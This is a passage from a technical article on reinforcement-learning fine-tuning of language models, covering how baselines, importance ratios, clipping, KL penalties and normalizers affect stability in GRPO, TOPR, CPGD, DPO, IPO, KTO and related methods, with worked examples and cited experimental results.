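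The threshold is where the theorem predicts, but the theorem does not explain the collapse. At an offset of zero, it predicts that one answer per prompt survives and that this answer has an above-average reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, that answer is correct, so accuracy on the training problems should rise. Arnal and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to a loss of diversity, which a language model needs to handle many different problems. Damage through shared weights, which Le Roux and colleagues describe, is another plausible cause, and both could contribute.

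A prompt's eight advantages always sum to zero at an offset of zero, but they sum to +0.8 at −0.1, so each step at −0.1 contains a small net pull toward the behavior policy's answers. Negative advantages alone cannot explain the difference between the two settings, because they are similar in both. If half of a prompt's answers are correct, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 at an offset of zero and −0.9 at −0.1.

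This pull also affects wrong answers. When all eight answers are wrong, each still gets an advantage of +0.1, so training makes them slightly more probable. With an offset of +0.1, training instead makes answers less probable, even when all eight are correct.

With an offset of zero, the baseline is the ordinary group mean, as in GRPO. GRPO may still avoid these collapses, because it normally limits importance ratios and many systems refresh the behavior policy far more often than every 250 steps. Arnal and colleagues did not combine their offset with importance ratios or a KL penalty, which they left to future work, and they call for larger experiments before drawing firm conclusions.

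### Does a KL penalty make the baseline harmless?

A KL penalty toward the reference model changes which baseline is right, but the baseline still can't be chosen arbitrarily. The best policy is a resting point of the off-policy update if the average change in every logit is zero there. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) proved that without a KL penalty, this requires weighting each answer by the importance ratio for the whole answer, up to a constant factor, except when the answer's reward equals the baseline. The three-answer run with a baseline of 0.4 fails this test even though it ends on A, because its logits keep moving apart.

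With a KL penalty, one alternative is to include the penalty in the reward, so that each answer's reward is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At the best policy, this penalized reward is the same for every answer, so subtracting its mean makes every advantage zero, no matter which policy wrote the answers.

Suppose the reference model and the behavior policy both give answers A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and β = 1. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^r and rescales, which gives about (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). The penalized rewards are 1 − log(0.66/0.5) for A, 0.5 − log(0.24/0.3) for B and −log(0.10/0.2) for C. With unrounded probabilities, all three equal about 0.72. Without importance ratios, the policy stays at this optimum only if the baseline equals that value. A baseline of 0.65, the mean raw reward, would give each answer an advantage of +0.07 and pull the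 model slightly back toward the behavior policy.

Lowering the baseline by δ adds exactly δ times the supervised fine-tuning update on the behavior policy's answers. Cao and colleagues interpret this as pessimism, a deliberate caution about answers that the data cover poorly. Their results are theoretical. The condition concerns only where training can settle, and it does not guarantee that a language model with shared weights gets there.

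### What if the other policy writes bad answers on purpose?

So far the behavior policy has been an older copy of the model, and the danger has been setting the baseline too high. When the sampler is designed to find bad answers, the danger is setting it too low.

Such a sampler is useful because, as preference tuning succeeds, the model rarely writes its worst answers, so training has few chances to suppress them further. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second model to propose answers that the first model could still give but that a reward model scores badly. The target distribution for these proposals is proportional to π(y)e^(−βr(y)), where β now sets how strongly the sampler prefers low rewards. They also continue to train the first model with ordinary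 on-policy REINFORCE.

The original idea was to apply REINFORCE to the bad answers as well, with the mean reward of those answers as the baseline. This worked poorly because, among mostly bad answers, the least bad ones score above the mean, so training made them more probable. The model soon learned to write answers that were bad but not the worst.

The three-answer example reproduces the failure. If the model's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β is 5, the sampler writes A about 1 percent of the time, B 11 percent and C 88 percent. Its mean reward is only 0.07, so B, with a reward of 0.5, has an advantage of +0.43. A has a larger advantage, +0.93, but the sampler writes it so rarely that B's logit rises more than three times as fast as A's. If the sampler stayed fixed and this were the only training, Arnal and colleagues' theorem implies that the model would end up always answering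 B.

Using the sampler's mean reward as the baseline separates answers that are better than the sampler's average from the rest. This is reasonable when the sampler is about as good as the model, but not when it is much worse. If the baseline were the model's own mean reward of 0.65, B and C would both have negative advantages, −0.15 and −0.65.

Zhao and colleagues show that raising the baseline above the sampler's mean is equivalent to adding a term, proportional to the difference between the two baselines, that lowers the log-probability of everything the sampler writes. They therefore dropped the rewards from this part of training and lowered the probability of all the proposed answers. In preliminary tests, using the model's own expected reward as the baseline performed about as well.

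They evaluated the simpler version with learned reward models on two small language models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The training set held 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke harmful answers. Their method achieved a better tradeoff than standard methods between average return (reward minus a KL penalty) and the frequency of very low-scoring answers. The reward model also defined which answers counted as bad, so the result depends on its scoring.

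The guarantee in Arnal and colleagues' theorem does not apply when the baseline is above the sampler's mean. Zhao and colleagues kept the model usable by combining the downward push with ordinary on-policy training and a strong KL penalty. They usually got the best results when they gave the downward push a weight of 0.1 to 0.2 relative to the ordinary loss, and average return fell when the weight was too high.

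## How can disfavored answers from another policy be used without collapse?

Discarding every disfavored answer prevents the collapse but can reduce accuracy. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on only the correct solutions in their GSM8K data, training was stable, but test accuracy was substantially lower than with a method that also learned from the wrong ones.

The risk of collapse comes from continuing to push down disfavored answers that are already unlikely under the current model. Importance ratios weaken this push as an answer becomes less likely, clipping stops it at a threshold, and a KL penalty can reverse it. The experiments in this section all use automatically checked tasks, mostly mathematics, rather than human preferences.

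### Importance ratios over long answers

An importance ratio restores the push that on-policy training would apply. If the behavior policy μ produces an answer with probability 0.2 and the answer's probability under the current policy π has fallen to 0.001, the ratio π/μ is 0.005, so the push becomes 200 times weaker.

Answers with large ratios cause the difficulty. The ratio averages 1 over μ's answers, but a proof in *GEPO* (2025) implies that its variance is at least e^K − 1, where K is the divergence KL(π ‖ μ). If each token adds 0.005 to K, the variance is at least 147 for 1,000-token answers (K = 5) and at least about 22,000 for 2,000-token answers (K = 10).

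Practical systems therefore give each token its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios across the whole answer, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains. Most also limit the ratios. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested both choices on GSM8K with a model of about 1 billion parameters. The experiment used each batch of answers for 32 consecutive updates and ran each method twice.

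| Treatment of stale answers | Accuracy in the two runs (percent) |
|---|---|
| Token ratios with clipping | 53.8, 52.1 |
| Whole-answer ratios with clipping | 52.3, 53.1 |
| No correction | 48.1, 49.1 |
| Token ratios without limits | 48.0, 46.3 |

On-policy training reached 52.6 percent, so the clipped ratios cost nothing measurable. Ratios without limits did no better than ignoring the problem.

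### How does TOPR let go of bad answers?

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, treats good and bad answers differently. Let r be the reward after subtracting any baseline, and s the score. The average update is

Σ μ(y) r(y) s(y) over answers with r ≥ 0, plus

Σ μ(y) min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) r(y) s(y) over answers with r < 0.

Good answers keep their full weight whatever their ratio. This helps when the model has nearly stopped giving a good answer, because an ordinary importance ratio would then do almost nothing to raise that answer's probability. The weight of a bad answer falls with its probability and is capped at 1, which prevents a few bad answers with large ratios from dominating the update.

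The taper also keeps the loss from falling without limit. As long as π(y) is below μ(y), a bad answer with a reward of −1 contributes π(y) to the loss. Cutting its probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.09, the next tenfold cut lowers it by 0.009, and all later cuts together can lower it by at most 0.001. Without the taper, every tenfold cut would lower the loss by the same amount. Good answers can lower the loss only by a limited amount, with or without the taper.

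Le Roux and colleagues proved that the weight on bad answers must be able to fall to zero. Even a minimum weight of 0.01 would bring the logarithm back into the objective, which could then increase without limit as those answers became less likely.

They compared TOPR with other methods in the GSM8K experiment where plain REINFORCE collapsed. PPO made little progress because most answers soon left the range in which it learns from them. DPO, trained on up to 16 pairs of correct and wrong solutions, did better but stayed well below TOPR. Of the four methods, only TOPR greatly reduced the share of solutions without a readable final answer. A long pass over old answers is a hard test for PPO, which works best when the answers are refreshed after every few updates.

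On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's single-attempt accuracy and again beat training on correct answers alone. This comparison left out PPO, DPO and plain REINFORCE.

With the usual settings, ordinary importance ratios, which have no cap, performed as well as TOPR on GSM8K. Their gradients kept growing, but gradient clipping, which shortens any update above a set length, hid the problem. The team then loosened that limit from 1 to 100 and raised the share of wrong answers from about 33 to 60 percent. Under these settings, training with ordinary ratios damaged the model, leaving 31 percent of its solutions unusable, up from 12 percent before training. TOPR also did worse but still improved on the starting model.

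The choice of method matters much less when answers are only slightly stale. *Part II* (2025), the paper on the ROLL Flash training system, compared TOPR, truncated importance ratios and ordinary GRPO on mathematics, with answers allowed to lag the current model by up to two or eight versions. All performed about as well as training on fresh answers.

### How does the baseline set the share of good answers?

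With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline c, each correct answer has weight 1 − c and each wrong one has weight 1 + c. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, correct answers make up

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)] = p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

of the total weight, before any tapering. Le Roux and colleagues call this the effective proportion of positive examples. The table gives it in percent for two datasets.

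| Baseline c | 10 percent correct | 50 percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 100 |
| −0.8 | 50 | 90 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 10 |

The mean reward is −0.8 in the first dataset and 0 in the second. Using it as the baseline balances the two sides in both cases.

TOPR worked best when the effective share of correct answers was well below half. Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions each, one with 10 percent correct and one with 50 percent, and varied the baseline. On both, accuracy peaked when the effective share was around 10 to 20 percent and fell markedly above 50 percent. The best range was the same on MATH. When half the answers are correct, an effective share of 10 percent requires a baseline of 0.8, far above the mean reward of 0.

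Arnal and colleagues advise differently because their models collapsed unless the baseline stayed below the mean. Their method has no taper, so it keeps pushing against bad answers even after they become rare, and a higher baseline makes that push stronger. A higher baseline also strengthens the push in TOPR, but there it fades as each bad answer becomes rare. The model can therefore learn more from failures before they do damage.

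Even with the taper, a high baseline makes the policy more deterministic. Suppose good and bad answers alike are weighted by min(π(y)/μ(y), 1), as in truncated importance sampling. Because the score averages to zero under π, raising the baseline by c adds c(π(y) − μ(y)) to the upward push on each answer that π gives more often than μ, and nothing to the others. For example, if A's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, raising the baseline from 0 to 0.8 adds 0.16 to the upward push on A. The baseline tests covered only single rounds of training, so they don't show whether a high baseline would reduce diversity too much over many rounds.

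The comparison with truncated importance sampling also showed that giving good answers full weight helps when their effective share is low. In that case, training lowered the probability of nearly everything in the data, including correct solutions, and only TOPR recovered. At high shares the two methods performed similarly, though truncated importance sampling had a slightly higher peak.

The best baselines also concentrate training on hard questions, which might explain part of the result. With a single baseline for all prompts, a question with solve rate q receives a total weight of 1 + c(1 − 2q). At c = 0.8, that is 1.64 for a question the model solves 10 percent of the time and 0.36 for one it solves 90 percent.

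Choosing which answers to train on worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. In one variant, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

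### What does clipping leave unbounded?

PPO limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. With importance ratio ρ and advantage A, it maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function confines ρ to the given range and ε is typically 0.2. For a negative advantage, the push stops once ρ falls below 0.8. A disfavored answer that the model has already made unlikely therefore does no further harm, but it also teaches nothing more.

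PPO does not cap the probability ratio when a disfavored answer becomes more likely. This can happen despite the answer's negative advantage, because training on other answers changes the same weights. PPO then multiplies the downward push by the ratio, so one disfavored answer at a ratio of 50 affects the update as much as 50 such answers at a ratio of 1.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, blame this gap for many training collapses. Their objective replaces the ratio with its logarithm:

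min(A log ρ, A clip(log ρ, log(1 − ε), log(1 + ε))).

The gradient of log ρ is the score, so the ratio no longer multiplies the update. When a token's probability has grown, a separate "policy drift" penalty pulls it back toward its old value. The pull is proportional to ρ − 1, up to a fixed limit.

The next table compares the methods by the factor that multiplies each update. It treats an answer as a single unit and leaves out the drift penalty.

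| Method | Bad answer, ratio 0.005 | Bad answer, ratio 5 | Good answer, ratio 0.005 | Good answer, ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance ratio | 0.005 | 5 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Truncated importance ratio | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| TOPR | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | 0 | 5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CPGD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues tested these ideas on QwenVL2.5-7B, a model that takes images and text as input. They trained it on 15,616 illustrated math problems without a KL penalty toward the reference model. GRPO, REINFORCE++ and the leave-one-out method all collapsed partway through long runs. GRPO remained stable when they capped the ratio at 3 for negative advantages, which supports their diagnosis. Adding the drift penalty also prevented the collapse.

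Dropping the ratio without any clipping caused a different failure. Training looked stable, but answers shrank to almost nothing, sometimes to just the tags that earned a reward for correct format. In shorter runs scored on six benchmarks relative to the starting model, CPGD reached 1.11, GRPO 1.06, and the version with neither clipping nor drift penalty 0.89. Removing only the drift penalty left the score at 1.11, so clipping accounted for nearly all of CPGD's gain over the version with neither.

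In the same experiments, subtracting the group mean as a baseline gave 1.09, while using raw rewards gave 0.85. The raw-reward score was lower mainly because of poor results on benchmarks other than the one matching the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that subtracting the group mean prevents training from penalizing every answer to a failed prompt. But raw rewards of 1 and 0 never penalize an answer, so this can't explain the gap unless other parts of the reward were negative.

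*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) likewise finds that training can work without importance ratios but needs some limit on how far each update moves the policy. It also notes that PPO's clipping provides no such limit when each batch is used for only one update, because the ratio is then always 1 and clipping never takes effect.

A software detail can also disable clipping completely. In one experiment in *Probe the Harness* (2026), the training program computed the ratio against its own recalculated probabilities instead of those of the older model that wrote the answers. Clipping therefore never acted, and a run labeled as corrected was GRPO without off-policy correction. Comparisons between methods for stale data are reliable only if such details are implemented correctly.

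### Why can later tokens cause a collapse?

Token ratios have a weakness that whole-answer ratios avoid, which is that they can keep pushing down tokens the model would almost never reach. Suppose the 50th token of a bad answer is now 20,000 times less likely under the model than under the behavior policy. The model would almost never reach the 51st token by that route, and a whole-answer ratio would reduce the push on every token to nearly nothing. With token ratios, a 51st token whose own ratio is 0.9 still gets 90 percent of its full downward push.

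Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced a collapse to these later tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,024 updates between refreshes. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 discarded so much of the data that accuracy leveled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, training progressed quickly and then collapsed.

To find the cause, they marked tokens in disfavored answers whose ratio had fallen below a threshold such as 0.0001. Ignoring the tokens after the first marked one prevented the collapse. Ignoring only the marked tokens did not, because their low ratios already made their updates negligible.

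Their method, μ-GRPO, drops a disfavored answer entirely if it contains a marked token, and uses the wide clipping range for everything else. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per refresh | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
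| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the loss from stale answers and trained about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary GRPO. These are the best checkpoints of each run, chosen on the same benchmarks, so they hide any late decline. Refreshing still mattered. With the number of updates fixed at 4,096, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 48.0 percent with four rounds of new answers and 45.7 percent with only one.

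*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes a similar rule. Training skips an answer if its advantage is negative and the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated it. The developers observed that this improved stability in some otherwise unstable settings.

Favored answers may also need such a filter. In *CARM* (2026), which used Qwen3.5-9B, filtering both favored and disfavored answers gave scores of 75.6 percent on AIME problems and 50.6 percent on a coding benchmark, while filtering only disfavored answers gave 60.3 and 42.2 percent. This is evidence against always keeping favored answers at full weight, as TOPR does, although the experiment did not test TOPR.

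### When does the push stop at the right place?

A correction should at least leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. Cao and colleagues proved that, among updates that give each answer a single weight and each prompt a single baseline, only two kinds can meet this requirement. The first weights each answer by its whole-answer importance ratio, up to a constant factor. The second adds a KL penalty to the reward and uses a baseline that equals the optimal soft value at the best policy. This value is the highest achievable average of reward minus KL penalty, which equals β log Z, where Z is the normalizer of the best policy's probabilities.

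Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only the answers with the highest reward. Bad answers in the data remain below any sensible baseline, so they keep pushing on the model unless their weight drops to zero. TOPR meets this condition when rewards are pass-or-fail. If the policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as μ, wrong answers have an importance ratio of zero and get no weight. Correct answers all have the same ratio, so TOPR's constant weight of 1 for them is correct up to a factor. But if a mediocre answer also has a positive advantage, TOPR keeps it at full weight, which pulls the model away from the best policy.

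With a KL penalty, all answers have the same penalized reward under the best policy, and that reward is the soft value. The mean penalized reward of a group of answers therefore equals the soft value at that policy, so we don't need to know the value in advance.

The penalty also causes training to raise the probability of a disfavored answer that has become too rare. Suppose μ and the reference model both give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with β = 1. If the current probabilities are 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, C's penalized reward is −log(0.001/0.2), or about 5.3. The group mean is about 1.5, so C has an advantage of about +3.8, and training raises its probability toward the optimum of about 0.10.

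Cao and colleagues show that this update is proportional to the gradient of the variance of the penalized rewards. Training lowers that variance until the rewards are equal, and the loss is bounded below because a variance cannot be negative.

The result covers a close relative of GRPO that handles importance ratios, the KL penalty and reward scaling differently. It also assumes that the model's own tokens fully determine what comes next. If a tool returns random results midway through an answer, the penalized rewards may differ between outcomes, and the best policy is generally no longer a stationary point.

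### What does a lower baseline do about missing answers?

Equal penalized rewards do not limit the probability of answers missing from the data. Suppose the model could also give a fourth answer, D, that the behavior policy never wrote. The penalized rewards of A, B and C are equal, and their variance is zero, whenever the probabilities of these three answers have the ratio 0.66 to 0.24 to 0.10. This holds whether D has no probability or has 90 percent while the others share the rest in that ratio, even if D is a terrible answer.

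For this reason, the guarantee Cao and colleagues prove for the group mean requires data that cover every policy training might choose. Lowering the baseline by a constant δ relaxes this requirement, because it adds imitation of the behavior policy's answers, which moves probability from D to answers with known rewards.

Cao and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that this amounts to pessimism, meaning that the trained policy does best under the least favorable reward function still consistent with the data. With the shift, the guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match.

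With the shift, the best policy is no longer exactly a stationary point, so the shift should shrink as data accumulate. In the proof, δ is (m − 1)/(2m√n) for n prompts with m answers each, or about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers each. Arnal and colleagues avoided collapse with a shift equivalent to 0.05, but they used no KL penalty, so the right size in practice is unknown.

### When does the pull toward the sampler do harm?

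Imitating the behavior policy is safe when that policy stays fixed, but can be unsafe when it is a slightly distorted copy of the model that changes after every step. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) demonstrated this in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen3-1.7B on the number puzzle Countdown, with answers written by a copy whose weights they had slightly altered. When the answers were fixed in advance, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the copy followed the model during training, those rewards were the least stable and group-centered rewards were the most stable.

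Their explanation is a feedback loop. With only nonnegative rewards, each step pulls the model toward the distorted copy. The next copy inherits that change and adds its own distortion, so the error accumulates. A low baseline therefore protects against stale answers from a fixed policy but can make a small, persistent mismatch worse.

Subtracting the group mean only weakens this pull, because the mean advantage is zero for the prompt as a whole but not at every point within an answer. It is positive after a promising opening, where training pulls the next token's probabilities toward the copy's, and negative after a mistake, where training pushes them away.

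Marek and Ryabinin's remedy is to center the score instead of the reward. At each token, they subtract from the score s its average s̄ under the policy that wrote the answer. The average of (r − b)(s − s̄) then does not depend on the baseline b, just as in on-policy training. Unlike an importance ratio, the correction s̄ does not depend on which token the policy drew, and it can be computed accurately from the 128 most likely tokens.

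In experiments with models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or beat methods based on importance ratios when the copy of the model that wrote the answers ran at reduced numerical precision. With stale answers, combining score centering with importance ratios worked better than using the ratios alone.

However, score centering alone does not weaken the push against a bad answer as the model becomes less likely to give it. If each answer is a single token with its own logit, the centered update equals the update that uses μ's mean reward as the baseline. Training on samples from a fixed behavior policy can therefore keep pushing down an answer that the model no longer gives.

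## What takes the place of a baseline in direct preference objectives?

In direct preference objectives, which train on stored answers and never compute an advantage, the normalizer Z takes the place of a baseline. Z makes the probabilities of the best policy sum to one. DPO cancels Z by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Methods for unpaired labels replace Z with a reference point, and methods that fit a model to numerical rewards need an explicit value for Z.

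The experiments below on pairs, unpaired labels and reward quantiles mostly use human preferences or learned rewards. The experiments on the mean reward and on learned or frozen estimates of Z use tasks with automatic checks.

### How does Z cancel in DPO?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

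1. Define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales:
π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best policy.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
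3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.
4. Put the model in training, π, in place of π* and maximize the probability of the annotators' choices. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)), where r̂(y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

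Computing Z directly would require a sum over every possible answer, but this loss needs only four probabilities. r̂ is the implied reward, the reward for which the current model would already be the best policy. Its normalizer is always 1, because multiplying π_ref by e^(r̂/β) gives π, whose probabilities sum to one. So among all the rewards that fit the same comparisons, DPO picks the one with log Z = 0. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO needs no baseline. They note that in ordinary RLHF, leaving out β log Z would not change the best policy but could make the gradient noisy.

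The update for one pair is

β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × (s_w − s_l),

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the two answers. The preferred answer gets a positive weight and the rejected one a negative weight of the same size. A group of two answers with its mean reward as the baseline behaves the same way: rewards of 6 and 5 give advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

They differ in the size of the weight. The group's advantages depend on the reward gap and stay at ±0.5 however long training lasts. DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns the comparison. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 once the implied rewards differ by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this shrinking weight could make the model degenerate. This fits the earlier results on stale answers, where nothing slowed the changes when the baseline equaled the mean.

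In the DPO paper's summarization test, human evaluators preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. The test compared the two methods as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of canceling the partition function Z.

### What does a pair leave undetermined?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, so it does not fix the level of either reward.

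| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Predicted chance that annotators choose the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 50% |
| First outcome | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Second outcome | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 80% |

Both outcomes have the same loss, although in the second the preferred answer has lost more than half its probability. This failure does occur in training runs. If annotators had compared every possible answer with every other, the gaps between answers and the rule that probabilities sum to one would determine every answer's probability. Real datasets compare a few answers per prompt and contain no information about the rest.

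Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes the target for the gap but not this freedom. Let g be the preferred answer's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), minus the rejected answer's. As Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) write it in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, IPO's loss is proportional to

(½ − βg)².

The IPO loss is smallest at g = 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. Past that point the weight on the gradient changes sign, and training narrows the gap. DPO's weight never changes sign, and if a dataset contains each comparison once, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the shrinking weight slows that growth. IPO still gives the two outcomes in the table the same loss, as DPO does, because their gaps are equal.

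### Reference points for unpaired labels

Users often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which leaves no second answer to the same prompt to cancel Z. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) borrow a solution from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares an answer's implied reward with a reference point δ, the average implied reward of the policy's own answers, which equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model. In DPO, the rejected answer serves as the reference point.

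In practice KTO estimates δ from other answers in the same batch and replaces negative estimates by zero, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*. They also describe a close relative, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), whose loss is

−log σ(r̂ − δ) for a desirable answer and −log σ(δ − r̂) for an undesirable one.

Here δ is a reward shift, the average of the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable answers.

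If training treats δ as a constant at each step, BCO's update is +βσ(δ − r̂)s for a desirable answer and −βσ(r̂ − δ)s for an undesirable one. The logistic function is always positive, so the label alone determines the update's direction. KTO uses the logistic function without the logarithm, so the size of its update is proportional to σ(r̂ − δ)σ(δ − r̂) for both labels. The table gives these factors for an answer with an implied reward of 0.

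| δ | BCO, desirable (up) | BCO, undesirable (down) | KTO, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Raising δ in BCO shifts weight from undesirable to desirable answers. In KTO, it shrinks the weight on both, because KTO gives most weight to answers near the reference point. In either method, δ cannot turn an update that raises an answer's probability into one that lowers it, whereas a baseline does this when it rises above the answer's reward.

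The balance between upward and downward pushes therefore depends on the mix of labels, which it does not with a group mean. If nine answers are desirable and one is undesirable, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean baseline is 0.9. Each desirable answer then gets +0.1 and the undesirable one gets −0.9, so the two sides balance. In KTO at the start of training, all ten answers get equal weight, so the total upward push is nine times the downward one. The surplus acts like imitation of the stored answers. If undesirable answers dominate, the surplus instead pushes the model away from the stored answers.

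KTO has separate multipliers for desirable and undesirable examples, λ_D and λ_U, which developers can adjust to correct an imbalance between the two. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer desirable examples, so a skewed mix is manageable. They also tried an offline version of PPO on preference pairs, with rewards of +1 and −1. In evaluations by GPT-4, it did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. Every pair contained one answer with each reward, so the mean reward was zero without an explicit centering step.

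BCO's shift, δ, can make a label imbalance worse. Ma and colleagues point out that standard BCO averages implied rewards over the whole batch, so δ moves toward the average for the more common label. Suppose desirable answers have an average implied reward of 2 and undesirable ones −2. With δ at the midpoint, 0, a typical answer of either kind has a factor of 0.12. If 90 percent of the batch is undesirable, δ becomes −1.6, and the factor rises to 0.40 for undesirable answers and falls to 0.03 for desirable ones. The total downward push is then about 136 times the upward push, compared with 9 times when δ is 0. To correct this, they keep a separate running average for each label and set δ to the midpoint of the two.

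### A baseline that links the two families

Contrastive Policy Gradient shows how closely pairwise objectives and policy gradients are related. Flet-Berliac and colleagues designed it to be as simple as DPO but able to use any numerical reward. Partly for that reason, *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the method with ratings from a judge model as rewards.

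Write R(y) for the penalized reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The update for two independently drawn answers y and y′ is

(R(y) − R(y′)) × (s(y) − s(y′)).

Each answer's penalized reward serves as the baseline for the other. When both answers come from the current policy, this is the leave-one-out method with a group of two. When the rewards are +¼ for the preferred answer and −¼ for the rejected one, R(y) − R(y′) equals ½ − βg, and the update is the same as IPO's.

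The answers may also come from any other source. If a behavior policy μ wrote both, the average update is

2 E_μ[(R(y) − mean of R under μ) s(y)].

This is a policy gradient on another policy's answers, without importance ratios. It works only because the baseline is the average penalized reward under μ. Flet-Berliac and colleagues proved that the objective has a single optimum, the same π* as in DPO's derivation, if the data and the reference model cover the same answers. The objective minimizes the average of (R(y) − R(y′))², which is twice the variance of the penalized rewards. Cao and colleagues later derived the same variance in their analysis of stale answers.

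A small simulation tested the choice of baseline. Three options had rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and the data contained mostly the worst one. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference model, the best policy chooses the three options with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and Contrastive Policy Gradient reached it. Training on the same data without a baseline made the policy worse than it started. Using the policy's exact expected reward as the baseline helped, but training still settled on the wrong policy. IPO also missed the target, as expected, because it maximizes how often an answer wins comparisons rather than its reward.

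The team then trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts from a fixed set of answer pairs. They measured quality with a learned reward model and did no human evaluation. At the best β for each method, Contrastive Policy Gradient achieved higher reward than IPO and DPO. The gap may be due to the extra information in numerical rewards, since DPO and IPO were trained only on which answer scored higher. When β was too low, the reward of generated summaries collapsed even though the validation loss looked normal.

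### What happens when Z has to be supplied?

A method that learns from one rewarded answer at a time can fit the formula for π* directly, by minimizing

(r(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))².

The resulting update is proportional to (R(y) − β log Z)s(y), so β log Z is the baseline, and it does not cancel here. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss also sets a target for each answer's own probability.

Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a prompt are correct, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β, also called the temperature, is 0.1. Then

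Z = ½e^10 + ½ ≈ 11,014, and β log Z ≈ 0.93.

The mean reward is only 0.5. The exact baseline, β log Z, is higher because the exponential gives almost all the weight to correct answers, which puts the baseline just below the best reward. At higher temperatures β log Z falls toward the mean, reaching 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10.

To see the effect on ordinary answers, we can add a partly correct answer with a reward of 0.7 that is too rare to change either number. For the table, we assume that the reference model wrote the answers, each answer has its own logit, and training converges.

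| Answer | First push, exact Z | First push, mean reward | Final probability relative to the start, exact Z | Final probability relative to the start, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | +0.07 | +0.5 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
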